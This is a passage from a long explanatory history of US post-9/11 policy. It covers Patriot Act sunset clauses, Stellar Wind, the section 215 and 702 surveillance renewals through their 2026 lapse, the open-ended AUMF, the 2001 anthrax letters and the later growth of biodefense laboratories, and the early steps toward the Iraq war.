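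Leahy shared some of Feingold's doubts, but he expected the courts, congressional oversight and the sunset clause to correct mistakes later. The sunset clause did make Congress revisit the expiring powers in 2005, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. But it did not apply to delayed-notice searches or national security letters, so those powers could stay in force without another vote.

### Stellar Wind

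On October 4, the day Leahy and his colleagues introduced the Senate bill, Bush secretly authorized a surveillance program called Stellar Wind. It allowed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect international calls and messages to or from the United States without a court order. The NSA needed a reasonable basis to believe that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. Later disclosures showed that the program also collected records of Americans' phone calls and emails in bulk.

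The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a joint review by the inspectors general of five agencies, describes how the program began. CIA Director George Tenet asked NSA Director Michael Hayden whether the NSA could do more against terrorism. Hayden said that it could not under existing law, and then listed what would be useful and technically possible if he had more authority. That list became the basis of the program.

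Congress had at least debated the Patriot Act, but Stellar Wind bypassed the usual checks:

- **Courts:** The program did not seek orders from the FISA court for the interceptions.
- **The Justice Department:** Ashcroft approved the program on the day he learned of it. John Yoo was the only lawyer in the department's Office of Legal Counsel who knew about it, and his own supervisor did not. Yoo's first opinion directly on its legality came on November 2, four weeks after the program started.
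- **Congress:** The first briefings for members took place on October 25, the day of the Senate's final vote. Almost every senator was therefore voting to loosen FISA without knowing that the president had already authorized surveillance outside it.

Yoo argued that Congress could not use FISA to restrict the president's power to conduct searches for national security. His opinion did not discuss a section of FISA that allows warrantless surveillance for 15 days after Congress declares war, a provision that suggests Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. He also left out the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War, a leading case on how far a president can act without Congress.

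The president renewed the program about every 45 days, using an assessment of the terrorist threat. The CIA analysts who wrote the first assessments did not know how their work would be used. If a draft did not make a compelling case for renewal, a CIA lawyer could ask for revisions or more information about threats. Staff who worked on later versions called them the "scary memos." Such a procedure invites exaggerating the threat, because everyone above the analysts knew which conclusion would keep the program going. Still, analysts told investigators that the evidence of a continuing threat was overwhelming, and the NSA's inspector general found no intentional misuse of the program.

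The program met serious resistance only after new Justice Department lawyers read Yoo's work in late 2003 and doubted that parts of the program were legal. In March 2004 the White House renewed it without the department's approval, and several senior officials there and at the FBI considered resigning before Bush agreed to changes. The public learned of the program from *The New York Times* in December 2005, and by early 2007 the government had moved some of the program's activities under FISA court orders. *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), from Nancy Pelosi's office, quotes a *New York Times* summary that described the program's ultimate effectiveness as unclear.

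### The 9/11 Commission

The most thorough public inquiry looked mainly at the attacks, not at the new government powers that followed. In November 2002, after pressure from victims' families and initial resistance from the White House, Congress created the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, usually called the 9/11 Commission. Its five Republicans and five Democrats agreed on a single report, published in July 2004.

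The 9/11 Commission found failures of imagination, policy, capability and management. One example concerned Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the hijackers on the plane that hit the Pentagon. In January 2000 the CIA tracked Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected al-Qaeda members in Malaysia and learned that he had an American visa. It later learned that Hazmi, who had also been at the meeting, had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not have the two men put on a watchlist until late August 2001. When the FBI began looking for Mihdhar, an analyst told a criminal investigator in New York that he could not join the search because the information came from intelligence. The investigator wrote back angrily that someday someone would die.

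Congress adopted many of the Commission's proposals in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004. The law created a director of national intelligence to oversee the agencies, put the new National Counterterrorism Center under the director, and set up a board to review effects on civil liberties. The Commission also wanted the president to justify keeping each new power by showing that it improved security and had adequate supervision.

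None of these reforms exposed Stellar Wind, and most of Congress still knew nothing about it. In April 2005 the new director's office took over the threat assessments behind the program, and staff at the National Counterterrorism Center began writing them. The inquiry into the September 11 attacks had helped to create both offices.

### The case for the law

Bush (2001), in *Statement on Senate Action on Legislation To Combat Terrorism*, argued that the new law would help agencies share information and let the government treat terrorism like drug trafficking and organized crime. The search for Mihdhar is strong evidence for his point about information sharing. The Commission, which was not defending the administration, thought the sharing provisions were beneficial on balance.

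Critics can reply that the old law did not keep the New York investigator out of the search. The Commission concluded that he could have joined it, and that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules. In November 2002 the appeals court for FISA cases ruled that the 1978 law had never required the barrier the Justice Department had been enforcing. But officials had followed the mistaken interpretation for years, and a new statute was probably the quickest way to convince thousands of cautious agents and lawyers that they could talk to each other.

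This defense works well for section 218 and the sharing provisions, but it does much less to justify delayed notice in ordinary criminal cases or a weaker test for national security letters. Some of the problems before the attacks were not legal. Leahy said he shuddered to think how much information the government had collected but never translated, and Lofgren said that the immigration service had failed to build computer systems that Congress had already ordered. The CIA could legally have put Mihdhar on a watchlist in January 2000 but did not.

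## How long the post-9/11 powers lasted

Patrick Leahy voted for the Patriot Act partly because some of its new powers would expire at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them. Twenty-five years after the attacks, a few of those powers have lapsed and most have become permanent. Congress also set an expiry date for section 702, the 2008 surveillance law that replaced part of Stellar Wind, and let it lapse in June 2026. It set no expiry date for the Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF), which it passed three days after the attacks and which is still in force. Because the same shock produced powers with such different expiry rules, the record is a fairly good test of Higgs's ratchet effect.

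### The Patriot Act renewals

Sixteen provisions of the Patriot Act had an expiry date. In March 2006, a few months after the original date, Congress made fourteen of them permanent, including section 218, which had loosened the rule on the purpose of FISA surveillance. The other two, section 206 on roving wiretaps and section 215 on business records, were still set to expire.

A third power, the "lone wolf" provision of the 2004 intelligence reform law, shared it. In August 2001 FBI agents had detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen they suspected of planning an attack with an airliner. They wanted to search his laptop but concluded that they could not link him to a foreign power, a legal term that includes terrorist groups. The provision removed the need for such a link when the suspect was a foreigner engaged in international terrorism. Critics thought the old law would have allowed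 the search anyway. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) notes that the Justice Department acknowledged in September 2009 that it had never used the provision in an investigation. Congress continued to renew it for another decade.

Liu lists eight extensions:

| Enacted | New expiry date | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | February 3, 2006 | None |
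| March 2006 | December 31, 2009 | Safeguards for records orders and roving wiretaps |
| December 2009 | February 28, 2010 | None |
| February 2010 | February 28, 2011 | None |
| February 2011 | May 27, 2011 | None |
| May 2011 | June 1, 2015 | None |
| June 2015 | December 15, 2019 | Limits in the USA FREEDOM Act |
| Late 2019 | March 15, 2020 | None |

The safeguards added in 2006 addressed fears raised in 2001. Librarians had campaigned so hard against section 215 that people called it the library provision. Under the new rules, only three senior FBI officials could approve a request for library or medical records. The FBI also had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records it wanted were relevant to an investigation, and a business that received an order could challenge it in the FISA court. When a roving wiretap moved to a new phone, the FBI had to tell the court, normally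 within ten days.

That last safeguard did not work as its supporters had hoped. In 2006 the government began using section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The records included the numbers dialed and the time and length of each call, but not what people said. The NSA had collected these records under Stellar Wind since 2001. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant to finding terrorists because their calls were somewhere in it, and the FISA court agreed. Congress extended section 215 four times between December 2009 and May 2011. Before some of these votes, members could read a classified description of the program but could not discuss it in public, so the deadlines forced votes without an informed debate.

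### What the phone records were worth

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents, including a court order for phone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, created by the reforms of 2004, began to investigate. It had lacked a full-time chairman until that May.

In its January 2014 report, the board examined the cases the government offered as successes. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation." The records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect in seven years, a man who had sent money to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Most of the time the records duplicated what investigators already had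 or could have obtained with narrower requests.

Three of the five members also concluded that section 215 did not authorize the program and that the government should end it. The two dissenters thought the majority's test was too narrow, because quickly learning that a foreign plot had no American contacts was also useful. They had a point, but collecting a record of nearly everyone's calls was a large intrusion for that benefit.

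In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York also ruled that section 215 had never authorized bulk collection. The leak made that ruling possible because the published order named a phone company, whose customers could now sue. Earlier challengers to secret surveillance had failed because they could not show that the government had collected anything of theirs. The court ruled less than a month before section 215 was due to expire, so supporters of the program had to negotiate from a weak position.

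The three powers expired on June 1, and Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next day. The act required each records order to use a specific term, such as a person or an account, and prohibited orders limited only by a broad area or the name of a phone company. Phone companies would keep the call records, and the NSA could ask for those of a suspect's contacts and their contacts. If a suspect called a dentist and the dentist called a plumber, one order could produce both calls. The NSA shut down bulk collection when the powers expired, restarted it with the FISA court's permission during a six-month transition, and ended it permanently in November.

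The replacement did not last long either. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting three years of call records because phone companies had sent it data it had no authority to receive. It suspended the program early the next year, about a year before the power expired. In February 2020 the oversight board reported that the program had cost about $100 million over four years and led to fifteen intelligence reports. Only two contained information the FBI did not already have, and one of those led to an investigation.

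### The lapse of March 2020

On March 11, 2020, the House passed a bill to end the call-records program and renew the other powers. The Senate passed an amended version in May, after the three powers had expired. The House asked for a conference on June 1, but the bill went no further. President Donald Trump had threatened a veto because he was angry about the FBI's wiretaps of Carter Page, a former adviser to his 2016 campaign. Those wiretaps relied on an older part of FISA that has no expiry date, rather than on any of the three expired powers.

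On paper, the affected parts of FISA went back to their wording of October 25, 2001, the day before George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act. For new cases, the FBI could again get only a suspect's travel, hotel, storage and car rental records under FISA.

But the expired powers still apply to investigations that began before March 15, 2020, and to possible offenses that took place before then. Liu explains that the FBI could still seek a roving wiretap on someone who had engaged in international terrorism before that date. An investigation of a terrorist group or a foreign spy service can stay open for decades. The FBI also kept the power to use national security letters to get phone, bank and credit records. Expiry probably made some new cases harder, but outsiders cannot tell how many, because the investigations are secret.

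### Section 702

FISA court orders had replaced parts of Stellar Wind, but the government found them slow and restrictive. Congress passed a temporary fix in the summer of 2007 and section 702 in July 2008. The 2008 law also protected phone companies from lawsuits over their help with the earlier surveillance.

Once a year the FISA court reviews the categories of intelligence the government wants to collect under section 702 and the rules for choosing targets and handling data, but it does not approve individual targets. NSA analysts choose the targets, who must be foreigners they reasonably believe to be abroad, and American companies have to turn over the targets' communications. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that the program covers hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year and that, according to the government, more than 60 percent of the president's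 daily intelligence briefing relies on it.

The oversight board judged this program much more favorably than the phone records program. In July 2014 it found unanimously that section 702 was valuable and had helped the government discover and disrupt terrorist plots. Its main concern was the privacy of Americans whose messages with foreign targets were collected. Agencies keep many of those messages, and the FBI can search them for an American's name without a warrant. In 2023 a majority of the board recommended that a court approve such searches.

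Congress renewed section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The first two renewals added few limits. The third, which followed years of reports that FBI agents had broken the rules on searches, made 56 changes to the law. According to Lawfare, the Justice Department's inspector general and the FISA court later found that the FBI was complying better, and its searches for Americans fell sharply. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026) reported that by the spring of 2026 supporters and critics could not agree on what the numbers showed. Still, this is the best evidence that a sunset clause can change practice without ending a power, because the FBI had to improve its record before it asked for another renewal.

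Courts had less effect. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, a federal appeals court in 2019 and a trial judge in December 2024 supported the argument that the searches require a warrant unless a recognized exception applies. The FISA court rejected that argument.

### June 12, 2026

The 2024 renewal ran out on April 20, 2026, and Congress extended it by ten days and then by 45. The House passed a three-year renewal on April 29, but the Senate did not. Many Democrats and a group of Republicans led by Thomas Massie wanted a warrant requirement. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with little relevant experience, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to renew the law while he held the post. On June 11, the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, with nineteen Republicans and nearly all Democrats voting against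 it (AP, 2026).

Section 702 expired at the end of the next day, its first lapse since 2008. Five days later Trump announced he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill.

Collection continued. The FISA court had approved the program for another year in March, and McDaniel reports that the law lets collection continue until that approval runs out, with companies still obliged to cooperate. But Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, pointed out that no court had tested this theory. His Senate counterpart, Mark Warner, told The Washington Times (2026) that communications companies had warned Congress in 2024 that they would not consider the court's approval sufficient. They wanted the statute's legal protection.

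Before the deadline, members of both parties had given dire warnings about a lapse. A month after it, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found Congress in no hurry, probably in part because the intelligence was still arriving. This calm shows that an expiry date creates little pressure when the power continues for nine months after it. The warnings may still have been sound, since they concerned a loss of intelligence that had not happened.

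As of November 20, 2026, Congress had not renewed section 702. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the existing court orders expire on March 17, 2027. Himes and Warner wanted a renewal before the new Congress, in which Democrats would control both houses and reformers would have more influence. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the law, opposed renewal without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to getting them. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The advocacy group Demand Progress and 26 other organizations urged congressional leaders not to do so (*Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). Congress had used this tactic before, extending section 215 through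 a defense spending bill in 2009 and section 702 through a defense bill in 2023. Both times, members who opposed the surveillance could vote against it only by voting against the whole bill.

### The war authorization

The AUMF passed the Senate 98 to 0 and the House 420 to 1, with only Barbara Lee of California opposed. Its 60-word operative sentence lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organizations or persons that he determines planned, authorized, committed or aided the September 11 attacks, or that harbored those who did. The purpose is to prevent future terrorism by those groups.

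Congress removed a clause from the White House's first draft that would also have let the president "deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression." The final text ties every use of force to the attacks, but it names no enemy or country, requires no report on which groups it covers, and has no end date.

Successive administrations applied it to more groups over time:

1. Al-Qaeda and the Taliban were plainly covered.
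2. Lawyers added "associated forces," a phrase that does not appear in the AUMF. They meant organized groups that had joined al-Qaeda's fight against the United States or its partners. Courts accepted the idea in cases about detention, and Congress put it into a detention law in 2011.
3. In 2014 the Obama administration applied the AUMF to the Islamic State, a group that had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq. Al-Qaeda had disowned it that February, and the two were fighting each other in Syria.
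4. In 2016 the administration confirmed that it counted al-Shabaab, which had not existed in 2001, as an associated force.

The idea of associated forces is reasonably based on the laws of war, which allow a country to fight its enemy's allies. Counting the Islamic State as part of the enemy is much harder to defend, because it was at war with al-Qaeda. The administration replied that the Islamic State had been fighting Americans since 2004, when it belonged to al-Qaeda, and that a split between terrorists should not end the president's authority. This is a sensible argument for a new authorization, but Congress never passed one. Some members wanted tighter limits than others would accept, and the bombing continued without a vote.

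Army captain Nathan Smith sued in 2016, arguing that the war against the Islamic State was illegal, but a judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the AUMF covered the war. In 2017 the House Appropriations Committee accepted Lee's proposal to repeal the AUMF with an eight-month delay, but House leaders removed it before the bill reached the floor. That September the Senate voted 61 to 36 to set aside a similar proposal.

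Congress did repeal two other war laws in the annual defense bill of December 2025, the 1991 authorization for the Gulf War and the 2002 authorization for the invasion of Iraq. Saddam Hussein, the enemy in both wars, had lost power 22 years earlier. Presidents had still made some use of the 2002 law, which the first Trump administration cited when it killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad in January 2020. But no current operation depended on either law. The repeal did not affect the 2001 AUMF, on which presidents still relied.

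### Does the ratchet fit?

Section 215 does not fit well with Higgs's ratchet, in which emergency powers shrink only partway. Bulk collection ended, and for new cases the statute returned to its wording before the Patriot Act. The Patriot Act as a whole fits better because it lost a few disputed powers and kept most of the rest, including delayed-notice searches and national security letters.

Section 702 does not fit the ratchet pattern well, because it shows little sign of retreat. The program grew from about 89,000 targets in 2013 to about 246,000 in 2022, according to government transparency reports, even though Congress added rules. It is uncertain how much of this was due to September 11. The 1978 law had left most foreign calls carried by satellite outside the court's control. By 2001, much of that traffic had moved to cables on American soil, where the law required a court order.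 Congress would probably have had to change the rules eventually even without the attacks, although it might have given the court a stronger role.

American troops left Afghanistan in 2021, and the wars that followed the attacks became much smaller, but the president's legal power to fight them under the AUMF did not shrink. A historian who measured only troops or spending would conclude that the government had returned to normal after the emergency. Higgs cared more about authority, which in this case expanded to cover enemies beyond the original one.

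He also thought emergency powers survive mainly because people get used to them. The evidence for this is mixed. Only one senator voted against the Patriot Act, whereas by 2026 nearly all House Democrats were willing to let section 702 expire. But that vote was largely a protest against Pulte, so it is poor evidence that most of them had turned against the program.

Powers expired without Congress having decided that the country could do without them. Both houses passed renewals in 2020, but in different versions, and in 2026 the House passed one six weeks before the lapse. Bulk collection is the clearest case of a program ending on its merits, and ending it took a leak, a critical report and a court ruling as well as a deadline. The sunset clauses were most useful when critics already knew what the government was doing and could ask for specific changes, as in 2015 and 2024. The AUMF's critics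 also knew what the government was doing, but the authorization had no expiration date. To end it they would need both houses and probably a president's signature, whereas opponents of section 702 needed only to block a renewal.

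## The anthrax letters and the growth of biodefense

In September and October 2001, while Congress was negotiating the Patriot Act, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to news organizations and to two senators closely involved in the bill, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. The letters killed five people: a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. At least 17 others fell ill, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), which set out the government's case when it closed the investigation. Spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and a New Jersey sorting center stayed closed until March 2005.

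Biodefense, the work of preparing for biological attacks, depends on dual-use technology, which can serve both defensive and harmful ends. Researchers who test an anthrax vaccine have to grow large quantities of the bacteria and expose animals to airborne spores, and an attacker needs many of the same skills. The sender's identity therefore mattered to policy as well as to the criminal investigation. The country seemed to need more defensive research if the anthrax came from abroad, but more research might add to the danger if the anthrax came from an American laboratory.

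### Suspicion of Iraq and al-Qaeda

The writer evidently wanted people to blame Islamist terrorists. All four recovered letters bore the date of the hijackings and ended with "Allah is great." On October 12 Vice President Dick Cheney said that "the only responsible thing" was to proceed on the basis that the cases could be linked (VOA's *Cheney* (2001)). When a reporter asked President Bush three days later about a link to Osama bin Laden, he said there might be one but that he had "no hard data yet" (Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). By October 20 he was saying that investigators had no evidence connecting the letters to the September 11 network (Dawn's *Anthrax not linked to Osama* (2001)).

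The press was often less careful. On October 14 *The Observer*, a British newspaper, reported that American investigators had blamed Iraq. Gabriel (2001), who copied the article to a mailing list, noticed that it also appeared under a headline attributing the accusation to "US hawks" rather than to investigators.

Much of the case against Iraq depended on how the powder had been made. On October 25, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* reported that, according to experts, the spores in the letter to Daschle had a coating that only a government laboratory in the United States, the former Soviet Union or Iraq could have produced. The next evening, despite a White House denial, ABC News said the coating contained bentonite, an additive that, as far as it knew, only one country had used in biological weapons. Salon's *The unresolved story of ABC News' false Saddam-anthrax reports* (2007)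 quotes the broadcast. ABC cited four anonymous sources for its claim about bentonite, a mineral that Iraq had used in its weapons program, according to CBS News' *Bentonite*. Three days later, federal officials said that further tests had found no bentonite, according to Whitehair's *U.S. Under Anthrax Attack; Bioterror Source Unknown*. The Justice Department later confirmed that the powder contained no additive of this kind.

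An FBI investigator quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Answers in Anthrax Probe Only Yield More Questions* said nobody knew whether the source was a disgruntled individual, Afghanistan, Russia or Iraq. Talking Points Memo's *Former FBI Agent Says White House Pressured Bureau To Blame Anthrax* repeats a New York *Daily News* report in which a retired FBI official claimed that the White House had repeatedly pressed the bureau's director, Robert Mueller, to prove that al-Qaeda was responsible. The claim comes from a single unnamed source, and if the pressure existed, it did not stop Bush from saying publicly that there was no evidence.

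The best early evidence suggested a source in the United States. On October 25 Tom Ridge, the homeland security director, announced that all the samples belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and sent to the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The strain was not proof of a domestic source, because laboratories around the world had since received it. But by late December, after months of searching, officials had found no Iraqi connection and thought the source was most likely domestic (Dawn's *Iraq not behind anthrax* (2001)). The mistaken suspicion of Iraq may still have influenced policymakers. Christopher Meyer, the British ambassador in Washington at the time, recalled that the scare had "steamed up" policymakers and helped turn them against Saddam Hussein, according to a press report quoted in emptywheel's *Anthrax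 Attack Used to Justify the Iraq War* (2009).

### The flask at Fort Detrick

In August 2002 the public learned that the FBI was interested in Steven Hatfill, who had worked at Fort Detrick in the late 1990s. He was the first American scientist to be widely suspected, and he was wrongly suspected. He had been able to get the Ames strain at Fort Detrick, but he had never had access to the rooms that held the batch investigators eventually identified.

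Finding that batch took years, partly because scientists had to invent the tests. When they grew spores from the letters on plates, mutations made a few colonies look different from the rest. The FBI's scientists developed tests for four of these mutations and used them to check samples of the Ames strain collected from laboratories in the United States and abroad. In 2007 the search led to a flask called RMR-1029, which a vaccine researcher named Bruce Ivins had kept at Fort Detrick since 1997.

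*High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, describes how Ivins analyzed spores from the mailings and advised the FBI in the first months of the case. In 2003 he received the Defense Department's highest civilian award for his work on the anthrax vaccine. Prosecutors came to believe that he had sent the letters. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night before each mailing and could not explain why. He had also feared that the government would end his vaccine program, which the attacks revived. He took a fatal overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors could seek an indictment. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

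The FBI had asked the National Research Council to review the science. Its 2011 report concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with Ivins's flask, but the link was weaker than the Justice Department had stated, because similar mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. Even if the spores in the letters did descend from the flask, someone must have grown a new batch from its contents. The committee could not tell whether this would have taken two or three days or several months, which makes Ivins's late nights harder to interpret. Near the end of its work, the committee also learned of samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly had an anthrax program. Some tests found traces of Ames DNA and others did not, and no live anthrax grew from the samples. The committee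 wanted a fuller review of them.

None of this cleared Ivins. The committee did not consider his guilt or evidence such as his emails and the envelopes. The case against him was substantial, but it was largely circumstantial and no jury ever heard it. The evidence against Iraq was far weaker. By the time the government concluded that the attack had come from inside its own biodefense program, it had already made that program much larger.

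### More money and stricter rules

Congressional funding for civilian biodefense rose nearly eightfold, from $690 million in fiscal 2001 to $5.4 billion in fiscal 2008, according to one group's calculation cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories*. The letters contributed to the increase, but so did the hijackings, which had made every kind of terrorism seem more likely, and officials' worries about new natural diseases.

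Part of the money went to Project BioShield, which Bush proposed in January 2003 and Congress enacted in July 2004. Drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for diseases that almost nobody catches, because the government was the only likely buyer. BioShield set aside about $5.6 billion over ten years so that companies could count on a purchase if they succeeded. The law also let the Food and Drug Administration authorize unapproved products in an emergency. The first large contract went to VaxGen, a small, inexperienced California company that was to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877 million. VaxGen missed its deadlines, and the government canceled the contract in December 2006.

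Regulation of dangerous pathogens grew in the same years. A 1996 law, which Congress passed after the Oklahoma City bombing, had created a list of "select agents," pathogens and toxins that terrorists might use. It regulated their transfer between laboratories but not their possession, so a laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any could keep it without registering. Congress closed this gap in two steps:

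- **The Patriot Act (2001)** made it a crime to possess a biological agent in a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justified. It also barred certain people from having select agents, including some foreigners and people with criminal records.
- **The Bioterrorism Act (2002)** required laboratories to register before they possessed or used select agents, to write security plans and to report thefts and losses. Everyone with access needed an FBI background check.

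About 200 institutions gave away or destroyed their stocks rather than register under a law meant to make biodefense safer. Some academics left the field because they thought the rules made research too burdensome to continue.

The rules were better suited to keeping out strangers than catching a trusted insider. The background check was a database search for records such as criminal convictions and long involuntary commitments to psychiatric hospitals. Ivins kept his security clearance during the investigation and passed a polygraph test about the attacks. In November 2007, the month he lost access to the high-containment laboratories, the Army certified him under its program for checking the reliability of laboratory staff.

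The Bush administration was less interested in international checks. In July 2001 it had rejected a draft protocol to strengthen compliance with the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. After the letters, it still did not support the protocol and talked instead about national laws against the use and transfer of such weapons.

### Who was counting the laboratories

American guidelines divide biological laboratories into four safety levels, and "high-containment" usually means the top two. Level 3 laboratories handle pathogens, such as anthrax bacteria, that can spread through the air and cause serious disease. They control who enters and keep air flowing inward. Level 4, for pathogens such as the Ebola virus, adds barriers, including protective suits or sealed cabinets.

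For most of the previous fifty years only two American institutions had level 4 laboratories. Three more acquired them in the 1990s, so some expansion had begun before the letters. By 2009 there were seven level 4 laboratories, and GAO expected the number to reach thirteen. Level 3 laboratories spread much more widely. State public health departments had 69 level 3 laboratories in 2001 and 139 in 2003, and by 2009 every state had at least one.

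GAO's figures for the select agent office at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which inspects most of the registered laboratories, begin in 2004:

| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions with registered level 3 laboratories | 150 | 242 |
| Registered level 3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 |
| People with approved access to select agents | 8,335 | 10,365 |
| Inspectors | 25 | 28 |
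| Annual budget | $14.2 million | $12.1 million |

The number of laboratories per inspector rose from about 17 to 49. These figures somewhat exaggerate the change in workload, because some institutions counted each room as a laboratory and others counted a whole suite as one.

Nobody had a complete count of high-containment laboratories, because level 3 laboratories that did not work with select agents did not have to register. GAO asked twelve federal agencies whether they knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had, and whether it was their job to find out. All twelve answered no to both. Several agencies had paid for construction to meet their own needs, but none had worked out how many laboratories the country needed. GAO thought this was understandable in the emergency of 2001 but not more than seven years later. Britain, by contrast, required new high-containment laboratories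 to get a license or the regulator's consent before starting work with many pathogens.

Intelligence officials told GAO that the unregistered laboratories mattered because a determined scientist could easily carry a small sample out of a regulated laboratory and grow it in an unregulated one. They also said that after another anthrax attack, investigators would have no list of these laboratories to search.

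Oversight of registered laboratories also had gaps. In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a disease that can damage the nervous system, while cleaning a chamber used in an experiment. Federal inspectors visited thirteen days later and noticed nothing. The law required the university to report the infection, but it did not do so until an outside watchdog group came across the case a year later. The health department's inspector general examined 15 universities and found that 11 did not fully comply with the select agent rules. So scrutiny had increased for individual scientists and their pathogens, but not for the expansion as a whole. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reported that GAO was still asking for a national strategy in 2014, after CDC's own laboratories had exposed workers to anthrax and mishandled bird flu.

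### Did the response raise the risk of another attack?

MacKenzie wrote in *Anthrax attacks* that the country plainly needed better defenses, but to build them it had to strengthen the institutions that had apparently made the attack possible. MacKenzie added that if the sender wanted to get billions of dollars for biodefense, he succeeded. The Justice Department gave a similar account of Ivins's motive. GAO was more cautious, noting that his suicide had left no way to establish his motive.

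Access to dangerous bacteria is a concern whatever Ivins's motive was. Every new laboratory trains people who could misuse what they learn, and the theft of bacteria from a stock is very hard to detect. Ivins's flask originally held about 30 trillion spores. Ordinary counting error could hide the loss of up to 5 percent, or 1.5 trillion, and a thief would need only a tiny sample because bacteria multiply.

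How much the risk grew is uncertain. GAO pointed out that Ivins, if guilty, was the only rogue insider in some 60 years, during which several thousand people had similar opportunities. The true rate is hard to estimate from one case. If such attacks occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one every 11 years to one every 2,400. Between 2004 and 2008, the number of people with approved access grew by 24 percent, while the number of laboratories more than tripled. If each person poses the same small risk, the danger from insiders rose by about a quarter in those years, much less than the number of laboratories did. But there are no comparable figures for 2001 to 2004, when the expansion began. Accidents may also depend more on the number of laboratories and the experience of their staff than on the number of people with access.

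Supporters of the expansion can point to its benefits. Between October and December 2001, the country's network of public health laboratories had to test more than 120,000 samples for anthrax, so the states had good reason to want more capacity. BioShield money later helped buy a safer smallpox vaccine, which doctors used against mpox, a related disease, in 2022. The emergency authorization power in the BioShield law allowed Americans to receive Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, before full approval.

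These benefits are good reasons for the research and the vaccine purchases. They do much less to excuse the failure to count the laboratories, since a national registry would have cost little and need not have delayed any vaccine. The case for stricter vetting of staff is less clear, because some scientists told GAO that intrusive checks damaged morale, and a federal advisory board on biosecurity found little evidence that such checks could identify a dangerous insider.

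## From September 11 to the Iraq War

By the end of 2001, officials had found no Iraqi involvement in the anthrax letters and had no good evidence of any in the hijackings. The United States invaded Iraq anyway in March 2003. The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis. President Bush and his advisers justified the invasion mainly by saying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of these weapons and no active programs to make them.

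### The first ten days

On the afternoon of the attacks, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told General Richard Myers that his instinct was to hit Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, at the same time as Osama bin Laden, according to notes quoted by the 9/11 Commission (2004). Rumsfeld later explained that he had thought either man might be responsible. Bush also wondered whether Iraq was involved. It was the only country where American forces were still in regular combat, and as a former pilot he was struck by how well some of the hijackers had flown.

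Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, recalled Bush asking him on September 12 to see whether Saddam was linked to the attacks "in any way." Clarke's office replied on September 18 that there was no "compelling case" for Iraqi involvement and that bin Laden resented Saddam's secular government.

Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, was the most persistent advocate of attacking Iraq. He argued for it at Camp David on September 15. Two days later he wrote to Rumsfeld that even a 10 percent chance of Saddam's involvement would justify giving top priority to eliminating the threat, and he thought the odds were much higher. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Commission that Wolfowitz had always considered Iraq a problem and saw the September 11 attacks as a way to deal with it.

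Wolfowitz's proposal predated the attacks. Kaufmann notes that Wolfowitz and Rumsfeld signed a 1998 letter to President Clinton about Iraq with sixteen others, but advocates of removing Saddam had won little from Congress beyond $97 million for an exile group. Most experts thought the United States could contain him. Condoleezza Rice, soon to be Bush's national security adviser, wrote in 2000 that any weapons of mass destruction Iraq acquired would be unusable, because using them would bring "national obliteration."

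Bush chose to deal with Afghanistan first and did not immediately side with Wolfowitz. On September 20 he told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that Iraq was not the immediate problem. Both before the attacks and shortly after them, General Tommy Franks, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, asked for more planning on Iraq. Bush turned him down both times, but on September 17 he ordered the Pentagon to be ready in case Iraq acted against American interests.

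### From war plans to a vote

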